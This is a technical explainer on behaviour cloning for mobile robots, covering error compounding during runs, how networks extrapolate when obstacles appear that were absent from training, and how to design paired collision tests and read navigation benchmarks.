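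A simple case shows how the chance of a mistake during a run can be bounded without using the run's length. Suppose that the only commands are left, straight and right, that the expert always gives the same command in the same state, and that training selects one of 1,000 candidate controllers because it matches the expert in all of 1,000 recorded runs. A candidate that would disagree with the expert somewhere in more than 1% of runs has a chance of at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, of matching every recorded run. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 candidates is this error-prone and still matches every recorded run is therefore at most about 4%. So with roughly 96% confidence, the selected controller makes a mistake in no more than 1% of runs.

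If the total cost of a run is 1 for missing the goal and 0 for reaching it, the extra cost is then at most 0.01 at any run length. If every step can add a cost of 1, the extra cost can still grow in proportion to the run length T. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which run length affects such bounds only through the maximum total cost of a run and the complexity of the set of candidates. When one network handles every step, this complexity does not depend on run length.

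The calculation is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound. Suppose 1% of 100-step runs contain exactly one wrong command, measured along the expert's path. Then q is 0.01% and T²q is 1, which is also 1% of the maximum cost of 100. The bound grows quadratically if T increases while q stays fixed. But with a fixed number of recorded runs, longer runs provide more training pairs, so q can fall as T rises.

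### When commands are continuous

Both analyses require the network to match the expert's command exactly most of the time. A network can do this when it chooses between left, straight and right, but when it sets a speed, commanding 0.999 m/s instead of 1 m/s counts as an error. If it is off by this much at every step, q is 1 and the bound is T², although the total cost of a run cannot exceed T. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more data doesn't help. When a learner fits a gently sloping curve to n exact samples, its average error can fall to about 1/n, but the expected proportion of inexact answers remains 100%. Rounding the commands to a fixed set makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can grow during a run.

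The researchers therefore measured error as the distance between the two commands, much as mean squared error does. They considered controllers whose command depends smoothly on the current state alone, with either no randomness or the same random noise in every state. They also required the system to be *stable* in a strong sense, meaning that the effect of any disturbance decays exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when the commands are fixed in advance.

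Even under these conditions, errors can grow exponentially. There is a family of problems in which a learning method can achieve a small error on the expert's states, but for any method that returns a controller of this kind, the extra cost during execution on at least one of the problems is at least a constant times 1.05^T times that error, where T is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The guaranteed growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower for controllers that are allowed to vary more steeply or bend more sharply. The result covers every method that learns only from the recorded runs, including reinforcement learning from recorded data with known costs. It does not strictly cover the ReLU networks in the worked example because they have kinks, but they behave linearly between the kinks and can amplify errors in the same way.

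### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With one choice of the constant in the construction, and with a and b standing for the two state variables, the systems are:

System 1: a′ = 1.2a + 0.3b + u_a, b′ = −0.3a + 0.6b + u_b

System 2: a′ = −0.95a + 0.3b + u_a, b′ = 0.6b + u_b

The primes mark the values one step later. Both systems settle to zero if the commands are zero. In System 1, a would grow by 20% per step on its own, but a positive a lowers b, and a negative b then lowers a.

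The expert for System 1 commands u_a = −1.2a − 0.3b and u_b = 0.3a. The expert for System 2 commands u_a = 0.95a − 0.3b and u_b = 0. Every demonstration near zero has a = 0, where both experts give the same commands, u_a = −0.3b and u_b = 0. In both systems, a then stays at zero while b shrinks by 40% per step. These demonstrations are identical for the two systems, so no learning method can identify the system from them.

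A clone has to reproduce u_a = −0.3b, because the demonstrations contain it. It also has some response ka to a deviation in a, and the demonstrations don't determine k. The command −0.3b cancels the influence of b on a, including the pull that kept System 1 stable. What remains is:

System 1: a′ = (1.2 + k)a

System 2: a′ = (−0.95 + k)a

With k = −1.2, the clone corrects deviations perfectly in System 1 but multiplies them by −2.15 at each step in System 2. The best compromise is k = −0.125, but deviations still grow by 7.5% a step in both systems, or by a factor of about 1,400 over 100 steps.

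The full construction includes a second group of starting states to produce the first deviation. In these states, the right command depends on a complicated function that training can only approximate, and the approximation error leaves *a* slightly different from zero. Smoothness matters because, close to zero, a smooth controller behaves almost as if *k* were fixed. A controller that didn't command −0.3*b* could avoid the growth, but it would make large errors in the demonstrated states.

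The argument also depends on the dynamics being unknown, because someone who knew which system was in use could choose the right k. A developer knows that a command to the left moves a wheeled robot to the left, so the theorem does not imply that cloning must fail in the worked example. But plain behaviour cloning does not use this knowledge, so it can still produce a network with the term 0.5y.

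Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a four-dimensional version of the construction. They trained small networks on 8,192 demonstrations and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states, spread over five training runs. The execution error of plain cloning grew during training even as the validation error fell, so choosing the network with the lowest validation error would have meant choosing a bad one. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and over longer runs random commands did better than every trained controller. The researchers designed this system to be hard, so the simulation does not show how common this behaviour is in real robots.

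The exponential result is compatible with the earlier ones because it concerns commands that are nearly correct. An exactly correct command adds no deviation, so counting mistakes is enough in the first two analyses. Nearly correct commands add a small deviation at every step, and L determines how these deviations accumulate. The exponential bound also applies to the worst system in a family, not to every system. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the clone and the robot together are stable, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the training error, whatever the run length. This corresponds to L = 0.95 in the simple model, where the deviation never exceeds 20 times ε.

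### Ways to prevent the growth

The most direct remedy is to record data on both sides of the path. In the two-systems example, a single demonstration with a ≠ 0 would show how the expert responds to a. In the worked example, one demonstration from (−4, 1) would be inconsistent with the term 0.5y. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that if the expert corrects disturbances and its states are sufficiently spread out at every step, plain cloning with a smooth network avoids exponential error growth. The ratio of execution error to training error then grows no faster than run length, apart from a small term for the edges of the covered region. This holds even if the system is unstable without a controller.

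Disturbing the expert during recording is one way to widen the range of states in the data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that a single round of such data can be enough to avoid exponential error growth, provided the robot and the expert respond smoothly. Simple random noise works because it affects the robot through its commands, as the network's errors do. The noise therefore pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors would grow fastest, and the data include the expert's corrections in those directions.

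The researchers recommend mixing disturbed and undisturbed runs, because disturbed runs can be centred slightly away from the expert's normal path, and a network trained only on them may be less accurate on that path. They also tested the advice to store the intended command, using HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With disturbances of about 0.4 on commands between −1 and 1, training on the disturbed commands failed badly, while training on the intended ones improved performance.

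*Action chunking* instead changes how the controller runs. The network predicts several commands at once, and the robot carries them out without using new inputs in between. Using the network's feedback less often helps if that feedback is what amplifies deviations. In both systems above, deviations die away when the commands are fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for systems with this property, sufficiently long chunks keep the execution error within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the run. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted commands come from a controller that would be stable under some model of the system, even an inaccurate one. The chunks needn't be very long, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

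In their experiments on a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of commands greatly improved the success rate. Predicting more commands without carrying them out made much less difference. The arm had a low-level controller that tracked target positions, which made the system stable between predictions. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking made its performance far worse.

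The robot in the worked example falls between these cases. It follows velocity commands, so an offset neither grows nor shrinks while a chunk runs, and the guarantee does not apply. A low-level controller that tracked positions would fix this. Chunking also makes the robot slower to react. At ten commands a second and 1 m/s, it travels 80 cm during a chunk of eight commands without a new reading.

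More flexible controllers can also avoid the growth in some systems. Suppose a deviation x changes to either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, and the controller has no information about which. Any fixed response u = kx makes the deviation grow by at least 5% a step in one of the two cases. But a controller that alternates between u = −1.05x and u = 1.05x cancels the deviation within two steps, because each command reduces it to zero in one of the cases. A controller with memory can determine the sign from the result of its first step. Diffusion policies also did better than plain cloning in the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues. These policies generate commands by gradually refining random noise, so they can give different commands in the same state. But for systems that are unstable without a controller and have enough state variables, the researchers prove that exponential growth can occur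 with any learning method and any kind of controller if the expert's undisturbed runs are the only data.

### Measuring drift before adding obstacles

All these guarantees assume that the robot drives in the same environment as the expert. Goel and colleagues note that the guarantees become vacuous under even modest changes in how the environment responds to commands. Drift is worth measuring on the empty floor first, because it can distort a later obstacle test. For example, a network that commands u_y = −0.15 + 0.5y drifts far enough to the right to miss the disc by about 6 cm, so it would pass a collision test from (−4, 0) without responding to the disc.

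The check needs a simulator and many starting points, perhaps 100, that were not used in training. Some should be well away from the demonstrated paths. From each starting point, the developer runs the network and the expert separately and records the distance between the two robots at every step. If the expert is a person who can't repeat the runs, the distance to the nearest recorded path is a rough substitute.

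The developer first separates this distance into a sideways deviation and a lag along the path. A network that drives 5% too slowly is 15 cm behind after 3 seconds, which is usually harmless, but 15 cm to the side may not be. The developer then plots the sideways deviation against time, with one curve for each start. A curve that levels off suggests that L is below 1, and a steady rise suggests that L is close to 1. If a curve keeps getting steeper, plotting it on a logarithmic scale helps to show whether the growth is exponential, because exponential growth then appears as a straight line. An average over all the starts can hide a few runs that diverge, so the worst curves need to be checked separately.

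The runs should be long. In the simple model, L = 0.95 and L = 1.05 give deviations of 8 cm and 13 cm after 10 steps, which are easy to confuse. After 50 steps, the deviations are 18 cm and 2.1 m. The runs should also continue after the robot reaches the goal. With the network that always commands 0.1 m/s to the left, the robot passes within about 40 cm of the origin but then keeps moving left until the run ends.

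## Why the controller drives at an obstacle it was never trained on

With the disc back at (−2, 0.1), a network can hit it without drifting at all. The reason may be that the disc doesn't change the network's inputs, that it changes an input that had a single value throughout training, or that the demonstrations included obstacles but none like this one.

### When the inputs leave out the obstacle

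A trained feed-forward network is a fixed function, so the same input always produces the same command. In the worked example, the network's only input is the robot's position, which the disc does not affect until the robot touches it. The network therefore commands (1, 0) m/s until contact at x ≈ −2.49. If the disc stops the robot there, its position stays the same, and the network keeps commanding 1 m/s against the disc.

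Better imitation would not help with this concept shift, because the recorded expert would hit the disc too. Memory would not help either, because until contact the sequence of positions is the same as on the empty floor. A controller that uses only position therefore cannot swerve round the disc without also swerving when the disc is absent.

Recording new runs with the disc in place only gives such a network conflicting examples. Suppose half the training pairs at (−2.6, 0) come from the empty floor and contain the command (1, 0), while the other half come from an expert avoiding the disc and contain (0, −1). The network minimises squared error by outputting the average, (0.5, −0.5). This makes the robot swerve needlessly on the empty floor, and if it held this course with the disc in place, it would still clip the disc.

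The robot collides if and only if the disc lies across its path. The disc covers about 29° of the full circle as seen from the goal, so a robot driving straight to the goal from a random direction would hit it about 8% of the time.

Path geometry also matters in the experiment of Majd and colleagues, whose network steered a unicycle robot using only its two position coordinates and its heading. The network's two hidden layers and output layer had 40, 110 and 22 parameters, for a total of 172. After training it on an empty floor, they placed a disc of radius 0.2 m at (−1.5, −3). None of the three inputs depends on the disc, so the network drives exactly as it did before.

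No straight line from the robots' starting square to the goal touches this disc. The closest one, from the corner at (−3, −5), passes 26 cm from its centre. But the robots started with headings between 0° and 90°, and a unicycle robot has to turn before it can drive towards the goal. One that starts at (−3, −3) with a heading of 0° points directly at the disc and will hit it unless it turns quickly enough. Testing only robots that already face the goal might miss this problem. Because the disc stayed in one place, Majd and colleagues could later build a detour into the weights without adding an input.

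Larger networks fail in the same way. *EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv et al., 2026) trained policies for robot arms on 200 demonstrations per task, recorded with a free-floating gripper and no obstacles. The inputs were wrist-camera images and the gripper's state. Across nine simulated arms and three tasks, the average success rate was 90.0% without obstacles and 35.7% with them, and the arm collided in 57.6% of the runs with obstacles. The inputs also did not show where the rest of the arm was, so the policy could not keep the elbow or forearm clear.

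*DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated pick-and-place task. A policy trained only in free space succeeded in 6% of runs with a single cylinder added. The policy had about 10 million parameters, compared with 172 in the navigation network.

### When the obstacle changes a constant input

A range sensor gives the network some information about the disc, but training on an empty floor does not teach it what the reading means. Suppose the software divides the reading by the sensor's 5 m maximum. The scaled reading r is then 1 in every recorded pair, and an obstacle 1 m ahead gives r = 0.2. Before the ReLU, a unit in the first hidden layer computes

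z = a·p + w r + b

where a holds the weights on position, w is the weight on the range reading and b is the bias. Let δ_j be the rate at which the loss changes with z for pair j. The gradients are

∂L/∂w = Σ δ_j r_j and ∂L/∂b = Σ δ_j

Since every r_j is 1, the two are identical. Gradient descent therefore changes w and b by the same amount at every step, and so does Adam. The difference w − b keeps its random starting value, and the data determine only the sum. If training brings the sum to s, then

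w = (s + w₀ − b₀) / 2

where w₀ and b₀ are the starting values. An obstacle that lowers the reading from 1 to r changes z by −w(1 − r). The robot's response thus depends on how training happened to divide s between the weight and the bias, which has nothing to do with obstacles.

The one-unit network from earlier needs a total of s = 1 in its hidden unit. If w and b both start at zero, training splits this equally:

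u_x = 1 − max(0, x + 0.5 + 0.5r)

On an empty floor, this network behaves the same as the original. At x = −2.6, the sum inside the unit is negative for any sensor reading, so the robot keeps driving at 1 m/s however close the obstacle is. At x = −0.5, an obstacle 1 m ahead, beyond the goal, raises the robot's speed from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s.

Even the choice of units affects the response. If the reading stays in metres, its constant value is 5, so the weight changes five times as fast as the bias under plain gradient descent. The range term then supplies 25/26 of the total, and the same obstacle raises the speed to 1 m/s. Both versions match the expert perfectly on the demonstration from (−4, 0).

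### Centring, weight decay and scaling

Standardising the inputs changes the result again, because subtracting the mean turns the range input into r − 1, which is 0 in every recorded pair. The gradient for w is therefore 0, and w keeps its random starting value, as the weights on y did when every demonstration ran along y = 0. During training w has no effect, but it affects the command as soon as an obstacle lowers the range reading.

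The direction of the effect is a matter of chance. When the reading drops slightly, the turning command changes in proportion to the sum, over the active hidden units, of each unit's range weight times its effect on the output. The range weights started at random values centred on zero, and nothing in training depended on them. The network is therefore as likely to turn towards the obstacle as away from it, and as likely to speed up as to slow down.

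Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analysed the general problem in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. When all the training inputs lie in a subspace, such as the plane where the centred range reading is 0, the weights perpendicular to it keep their starting values. They proved that the trained network can be very sensitive to changes in those perpendicular directions. If there are enough of them, there is a single direction in which a fairly small change can reverse the network's answer for almost any ordinary input. Their theorems cover two-layer classifiers in which only the first layer learns, but the perpendicular weights stay fixed under any loss, because their gradient is zero.

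Those guarantees are weak when only one input is constant, because the lower bound on sensitivity then holds with a probability of at least 6%. But the typical size of the response is easy to calculate for the same random starting weights. With three inputs and half the units active, the output changes by about 0.41 for each standard deviation of change in the range input. An obstacle 1 m ahead lowers that input by 0.8 standard deviations. If the output is a turning rate in radians per second, this shifts it by roughly 0.33, or 19° per second, in a direction that depends on the starting weights.

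Melamed and colleagues also studied two ways to reduce this sensitivity. One is to start with smaller weights. The other is *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate α and decay strength λ, a weight that receives no other gradient is, after T steps,

w = (1 − αλ)^T w₀

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) derives the same kind of shrinkage for networks with more layers but no ReLUs, and *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes it for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay built in.

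The decay eventually takes the weight to zero, but this can be slow. If α is 0.001 and λ is 0.01, each step leaves 99.999% of the weight. After 20,000 steps, 82% remains, and after 150,000 steps, the length of training in CeDR-Nav, 22% remains. Adding the penalty to the loss and using ordinary Adam is much faster, because Adam rescales even a tiny gradient into a step of about the learning rate. Either way, once the weight is zero, the sensor no longer affects the controller, which drives into the disc at 1 m/s, like the network that had no sensor.

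Without centring, weight decay can have a different result if it applies to biases as well as weights. The data still fix w + b = s, and the smallest pair of values with that sum is s/2 each, so the range weight stays near s/2. If the developer exempts biases, as many do, the range weight falls towards zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation, the second part of standardising, can cause a more violent failure. Software often replaces a constant input's zero standard deviation with a small minimum. If the minimum is 0.01, a reading of 0.2 becomes (0.2 − 1)/0.01 = −80, while the other inputs mostly lie between −2 and 2. An untrained weight then produces commands in the tens of metres or radians per second. The motors cannot reach these speeds, so the robot drives or turns at its limit, in a direction set by the random weights. Even a reading 5 cm too short becomes −1, as large as an ordinary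 change in position.

OpenTau, a software library for training robot policies, avoids this by treating a standard deviation below 10⁻⁸ as 1. According to a comment in its code, a deviating value could otherwise reach about 10⁸. With this substitution, the reading of 0.2 becomes −0.8, which is a reasonable size, but the weight applied to it is still untrained.

This rule applies only to inputs that are almost exactly constant. A real sensor with 1 cm of noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 after scaling, and dividing by that turns the same reading into −400. Gradient descent does train the weight in this case, and pushes it towards zero because the noise does not predict the expert's commands. But any weight that remains is still multiplied by −400.

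### How small networks extrapolate

A controller could ignore the range reading r, multiply its speed by r, or divide its speed by r. On the empty floor r is always 1, so all three rules give the same commands and the same held-out error. With an obstacle 1 m ahead, r falls to 0.2, and for a normal speed of 1 m/s the rules command 1, 0.2 and 5 m/s.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two candidate functions agree exactly on the training range, noisy data from that range cannot reliably show which one is correct. Any test that uses such data, including cross-validation and held-out loss, is right at most half the time for at least one of the functions, however much data it uses.

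The network's behaviour outside the training range then depends on choices the developer made, such as how to represent the inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to compute sin x for x between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% inside this range and 155.9% between π and 3π. When they replaced the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x), the error outside the range fell to 0.3%, because values of x there gave the same input pairs as values inside it. A low distance reading has no such equivalent among the readings on an empty floor.

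A little data from just outside the training range can separate two candidates if they start to differ there, but in navigation they may not. If a careful driver ignores obstacles until they are 1 m away, recordings with readings between 4 m and 5 m look the same as those from a driver who always ignores obstacles. Recordings have to include close approaches to distinguish the two drivers.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that a ReLU network's output soon follows a straight line as the input moves away from the training data. They tested more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, and for each one followed the output from the edge of the data outwards in 5,000 random directions. In more than 96% of cases, a straight line fitted the output with an R² above 0.99. They also proved that the output approaches a straight line for infinitely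 wide networks with two layers.

One of their experiments resembles the range sensor's situation. They held one input at 0.1 throughout training and let it vary in the test. The function to be learned was linear. These networks can extrapolate linear functions well when the training data cover all directions, but with one input held constant, the error was much larger. Steering round an obstacle is harder still, because the right response is not linear. The robot should carry on as normal at 3 m from the obstacle and turn sharply at 0.5 m.

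One would expect straight lines from a ReLU network, because it computes a flat or sloping piece for each combination of active units. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), the outermost pieces extend indefinitely because no data beyond them require another bend. Saturating units such as tanh give a constant instead. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds an exception near the origin, where an infinitely wide ReLU network can follow a quadratic curve.

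*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reached a different conclusion for networks with many inputs. Across eight image and text data sets, the outputs tended to approach a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best answer possible without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training answers. The paper traces this to the later layers. Unfamiliar inputs produced signals that matched the trained weights poorly and shrank from layer to layer, until the biases largely determined the output.

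Normalisation can explain at most part of the disagreement, because Kang and colleagues saw similar behaviour with and without it. Layer normalisation rescales the signals within a layer to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the data. In their small experiments, the outputs of ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with the extra layer soon levelled off.

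The two groups also tested different kinds of change. Xu and colleagues used 1 to 32 inputs and moved them well beyond their training range. Kang and colleagues blurred images, rotated them, added noise to them or used images in a new style. These changes affect the pattern of the pixel values more than their size. The table applies each finding to a cloned controller with a centred range input and an obstacle 1 m ahead.

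| Work | Networks studied | Behaviour outside the data | Likely command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melamed and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU, data in a subspace | Random slope left over from the starting weights | Changes in a random direction |
| Xu and colleagues | ReLU, 1 to 32 inputs | Straight line | Keeps changing as the reading falls |
| Ziomek and colleagues | Networks with layer normalisation | Bounded | Changes, then levels off |
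| Kang and colleagues | Image and text networks | Approaches the training average | About 0.66 m/s straight ahead |

The first two rows are the best guide for a network with three inputs and no normalisation, and they are compatible. The output follows a straight line, and its slope comes from the starting weights if the input was constant and centred. A controller that uses camera images is closer to the networks in the last row, though not reliably. For example, Kang and colleagues found that one kind of image noise made an age-estimating network predict higher ages instead of the average, perhaps because the noise resembled wrinkles.

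A controller that reverts to the average command may keep driving forward. On the run from (−4, 0), the robot covers 3.95 m in about 6 seconds, so its average command is about 0.66 m/s towards the disc. If the demonstrations start evenly from all directions, the velocities cancel and the average is zero, so the robot stops. A unicycle robot's forward speeds don't cancel, because they are positive whichever way it faces. Its average command is again about 0.66 m/s, with almost no turning.

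Kang and colleagues showed the same dependence with image classifiers that were allowed to abstain. A network trained to predict the reward for each choice abstained more often as the images became less familiar, because abstaining had the best average reward. A standard classifier never abstained, since abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data. A cloned controller is more like the standard classifier, because its demonstrations contain no examples of stopping anywhere but at the goal.

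### When the demonstrations included other obstacles

Training with obstacles gives the network detours to interpolate between. Suppose the inputs now include the disc's position and radius, and the expert passes each disc with 10 cm to spare. For a disc of radius 0.5 m centred at y = 0.3, the expert passes on the right at y = −0.3, and for one centred at y = 0.5 it passes at y = −0.1. A disc centred at y = 0.4 is new to the network, but the midpoint of the two demonstrated detours, y = −0.2, clears it by the same 10 cm. CeDR-Nav's 3% collision rate on 300 unfamiliar maps suggests that interpolation can work well when the demonstrations contain enough clutter.

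Behaviour cloning works less well where the right command jumps. The expert passes a disc centred at y = 0.1 on the right, at y = −0.5, and a disc centred at y = −0.1 on the left, at y = 0.5. The midpoint of these detours is y = 0, which goes straight through the middle of a disc centred at y = 0. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its inputs, so if the network passes some discs on the right and others on the left, there is a disc position in between for which it steers to neither side. More demonstrations can narrow the range of positions where this is a problem but cannot eliminate it. Feedback helps, because once the robot is slightly to the right, the disc appears further to the left and the network steers away harder, but the robot has only about 1.5 seconds for this to happen.

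The controller can also fail on a new combination of familiar obstacles. Suppose every demonstration contains one disc, and the network has learned to go through y = −0.5 to pass a disc at (−2, 0.1). A second disc of the same size at (−2, −0.9) blocks that route. The network may have passed each disc safely when it was the only one, but no demonstration shows how to pass both together. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) proposes more generally that networks interpolate among the kinds of variation in their training data and become unreliable when an input varies in some other way. For example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 did poorly on inputs outside that set, and its accuracy fell as the inputs became less like the training data.

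A single range reading also does not show whether an obstacle is moving. If the robot drives at 1 m/s towards a stationary disc 1.5 m away, it has 1.5 seconds until contact. If the disc is approaching at 1 m/s, the robot has 0.75 seconds, but the reading is the same. A network that receives only the current reading therefore gives the same command in both cases. Adding the previous reading as an input would distinguish them, since the distance falls by 10 cm per step in the first case and 20 cm in the second. The network would still need demonstrations with moving obstacles to learn how to respond to the faster change. The drivers in the hallway study recorded none, which fits with the collisions when a person walked across the robot's path.

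Even policies designed for obstacles sometimes collide in tests with unfamiliar layouts. *ObstaDiff* (2026) describes a robot-arm policy that represents the target, obstacles and background separately. In cluttered agricultural scenes, it completed 75.41% of its tasks and hit an obstacle in 8.20% of runs. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) reports hardware tests with obstacles that were absent from the expert's data and in positions new to the learner. One method tested, GAIL, trains a policy by trial and error until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. The GAIL policy received its position and an overhead map, but it frequently hit obstacles or drifted off the expert's path.

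A network given an obstacle's shape may not use it. O'Mahoney and colleagues tested DemoGen, an existing method that inserts artificial obstacles into recorded demonstrations and plans a detour round each one. The resulting policy received the obstacle's geometry in both training and testing, but it avoided collisions in only 26.3% of runs on a simulated benchmark and completed the task without a collision in 20.3%. The researchers think the policy compressed the geometry too heavily for it to influence the path much.

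Success also depended on how much of the network they trained. In the single-cylinder task, they started from the policy that succeeded 6% of the time and added the obstacle's geometry as an input. Training only a small added part of the network lowered success to 2%. Retraining the whole network raised it above the 35% that their own method reached by training only the small part.

Interpolation also cannot produce a manoeuvre that none of the demonstrations come close to. O'Mahoney and colleagues left out about a fifth of the benchmark because, in those tasks, every recorded way of handling the object would have hit the obstacle. All the methods they compared, including the one trained with obstacles, had scored close to zero on those tasks.

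## Testing for collisions when obstacles are added

A developer has to test a cloned network with an obstacle in its way, first in simulation, because training error can't show how the network will behave near one. In a *paired test*, the controller runs twice from the same start to the same goal, once on an empty floor and once with an obstacle. The empty run shows whether the controller can reach the goal without the obstacle, so the developer can distinguish the obstacle's effect from ordinary drift.

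### A paired test

In the worked example, the developer can reuse the runs from the drift check as the empty-floor half of the test, then place the obstacle on or near each recorded path. Placing it without regard to the path wastes most of the runs. For example, if the disc is always at (−2, 0.1) and the starts are in random directions, a controller that ignores obstacles would still avoid a collision about 92% of the time.

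A better method is to choose a random point on the recorded path, at least 1 m from the start and the goal, and place a disc of radius 0.5 m with its centre up to 0.6 m to either side. If the path is roughly straight and the sideways distances are evenly spread, a robot that ignores the disc hits it in about 83% of runs. The developer can get the exact figure by checking each recorded path against its disc. If the network hits the discs about as often as its own empty-floor paths would, it is not avoiding them.

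The second run uses the same start, goal and time limit, and the same random seed if the simulator adds noise. The developer scores three results separately:

- **Collision:** whether the robot touched the obstacle.
- **Arrival:** whether it came within, say, 0.2 m of the goal before the time limit.
- **Smallest clearance:** the shortest distance between the robot and the obstacle's edge at any time in the run.

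For a point robot at p(t) and a disc with centre o and radius R, the smallest clearance is

c = min |p(t) − o| − R

where the minimum is over the whole run. A robot with a body also needs its own radius subtracted. A negative value means that the robot and the disc overlapped. On a physical robot, a laser scanner can supply the distances. Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2025), in *MonoMPC*, measured clearance as the smallest distance from any point on a path to any point in the laser scan.

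Checking only the recorded positions can miss a collision. At 1 m/s and ten positions a second, the robot moves 10 cm between records. If it drives straight through a table leg with a radius of 2 cm, the nearest recorded position may be 5 cm from the leg's centre, which gives an apparent clearance of 3 cm. Measuring the distance from the leg to the line segment between successive positions avoids this error.

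Comparing the robot's paths with and without the disc helps explain a collision. If the paths are identical until contact, the disc is missing from the inputs or has no effect on the commands. If the robot turned but still hit the disc, the network responded wrongly or too weakly. A drifting network can also miss the disc without changing its path, and such a run is not evidence of avoidance.

The whole test should cover several networks trained from different random starting weights, because those weights can determine how a network responds to a range reading that never varied in training. One network's good result may therefore not recur after retraining.

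### How many runs are enough

A short test without collisions says little about how often a controller collides. If the true collision rate is r and the runs are independent, the chance of no collisions in n runs is (1 − r)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper 95% confidence limit. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to 3/n.

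| Runs, all without a collision | Upper 95% limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A single collision in 30 runs raises the limit from 9.5% to about 15%.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent samples of the conditions that matter. Repeating one start and one disc position 30 times in a simulator without noise gives the same run 30 times, which counts as one run. The limit also applies only to the tested mix of starts and obstacles. If the developer puts a disc near every path, the test measures the collision rate for nearly blocked paths, but the rate in use also depends on how often paths are blocked. If the developer used the test runs to choose between networks, the chosen network needs new test runs.

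Pairing makes comparisons more efficient because only pairs whose outcome changes matter. Suppose adding obstacles changes the arrival result for six starts, all from arrival to failure. If obstacles made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so the chance of all six being failures would be 1 in 64, or 1.6%. The same calculation can compare two controllers on identical obstacle layouts.

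### Why arrival alone misleads

Suppose that, with the disc in place, one controller drives straight on from (−4, 0), a second stops when its range reading falls to 1 m, and a third goes round the disc with 10 cm to spare. In a simulator that lets robots pass through obstacles, the first and third both arrive. In one where contact stops the robot, the first fails to arrive, as does the second, which stopped safely. Collisions and clearance distinguish all three in either simulator. In the simulator that allows robots through obstacles, the smallest clearances are −40 cm, about 1 m and 10 cm.

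According to Lee, Heo and colleagues, in *RVN-Bench*, two well-known indoor navigation benchmarks, the Habitat Challenge and GOAT-Bench, ignore collisions completely. RVN-Bench instead ends a run at the first collision. In buildings absent from its training, DD-PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with nearly perfect scores on tasks that ignore collisions, reached its first goal in 88.6% of RVN-Bench runs. A version of NoMaD, a camera-based navigation model trained by behaviour cloning, did so in 75.1%.

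Lee and colleagues also report collisions per kilometre, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. The NoMaD version had 31 per kilometre. If collisions were equally likely at every metre, that rate would mean a 12% chance of at least one collision in a 4 m run and a 52% chance in a 24 m run.

Counting only collisions is misleading, because a robot that never moves never collides. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a similar problem with the comfort score in Bench2Drive, a benchmark for simulated driving. The score mostly measured how long a car stood still, and its correlation with stationary time across eight driving models was 0.97.

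A single combined score can hide the difference between a collision and a safe stop. Bench2Drive's main score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, and so does a car that stops safely halfway, before any penalty the stopped car receives for slowness or running out of time.

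### NoCrash, an early paired test

The original benchmark for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, counted a run as successful if the car reached its goal, even if it hit something on the way. The benchmark reported infractions separately. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test called NoCrash. It uses the same 25 pairs of start and goal positions in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run fails if the car has a collision above a set strength or runs out of time.

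The two networks tested were CILRS, which took a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction as input, and an older network called CIL. Both learned from ten hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Traffic | CILRS, training conditions | CILRS, new town and weather | CIL, training conditions | CIL, new town and weather |
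|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 90 | 79 | 24 |
| Regular | 83 | 56 | 60 | 13 |
| Dense | 42 | 24 | 21 | 2 |

The starts and goals are the same in every row, so harder routes cannot explain why CILRS fell from 97% to 42%. Missing demonstrations do not fully explain the drop either, because the expert braked for pedestrians and followed other cars in the training data. More demonstrations did not solve the problem. In most conditions, CILRS did no better, or did worse, with 50 or 100 hours of data than with 10.

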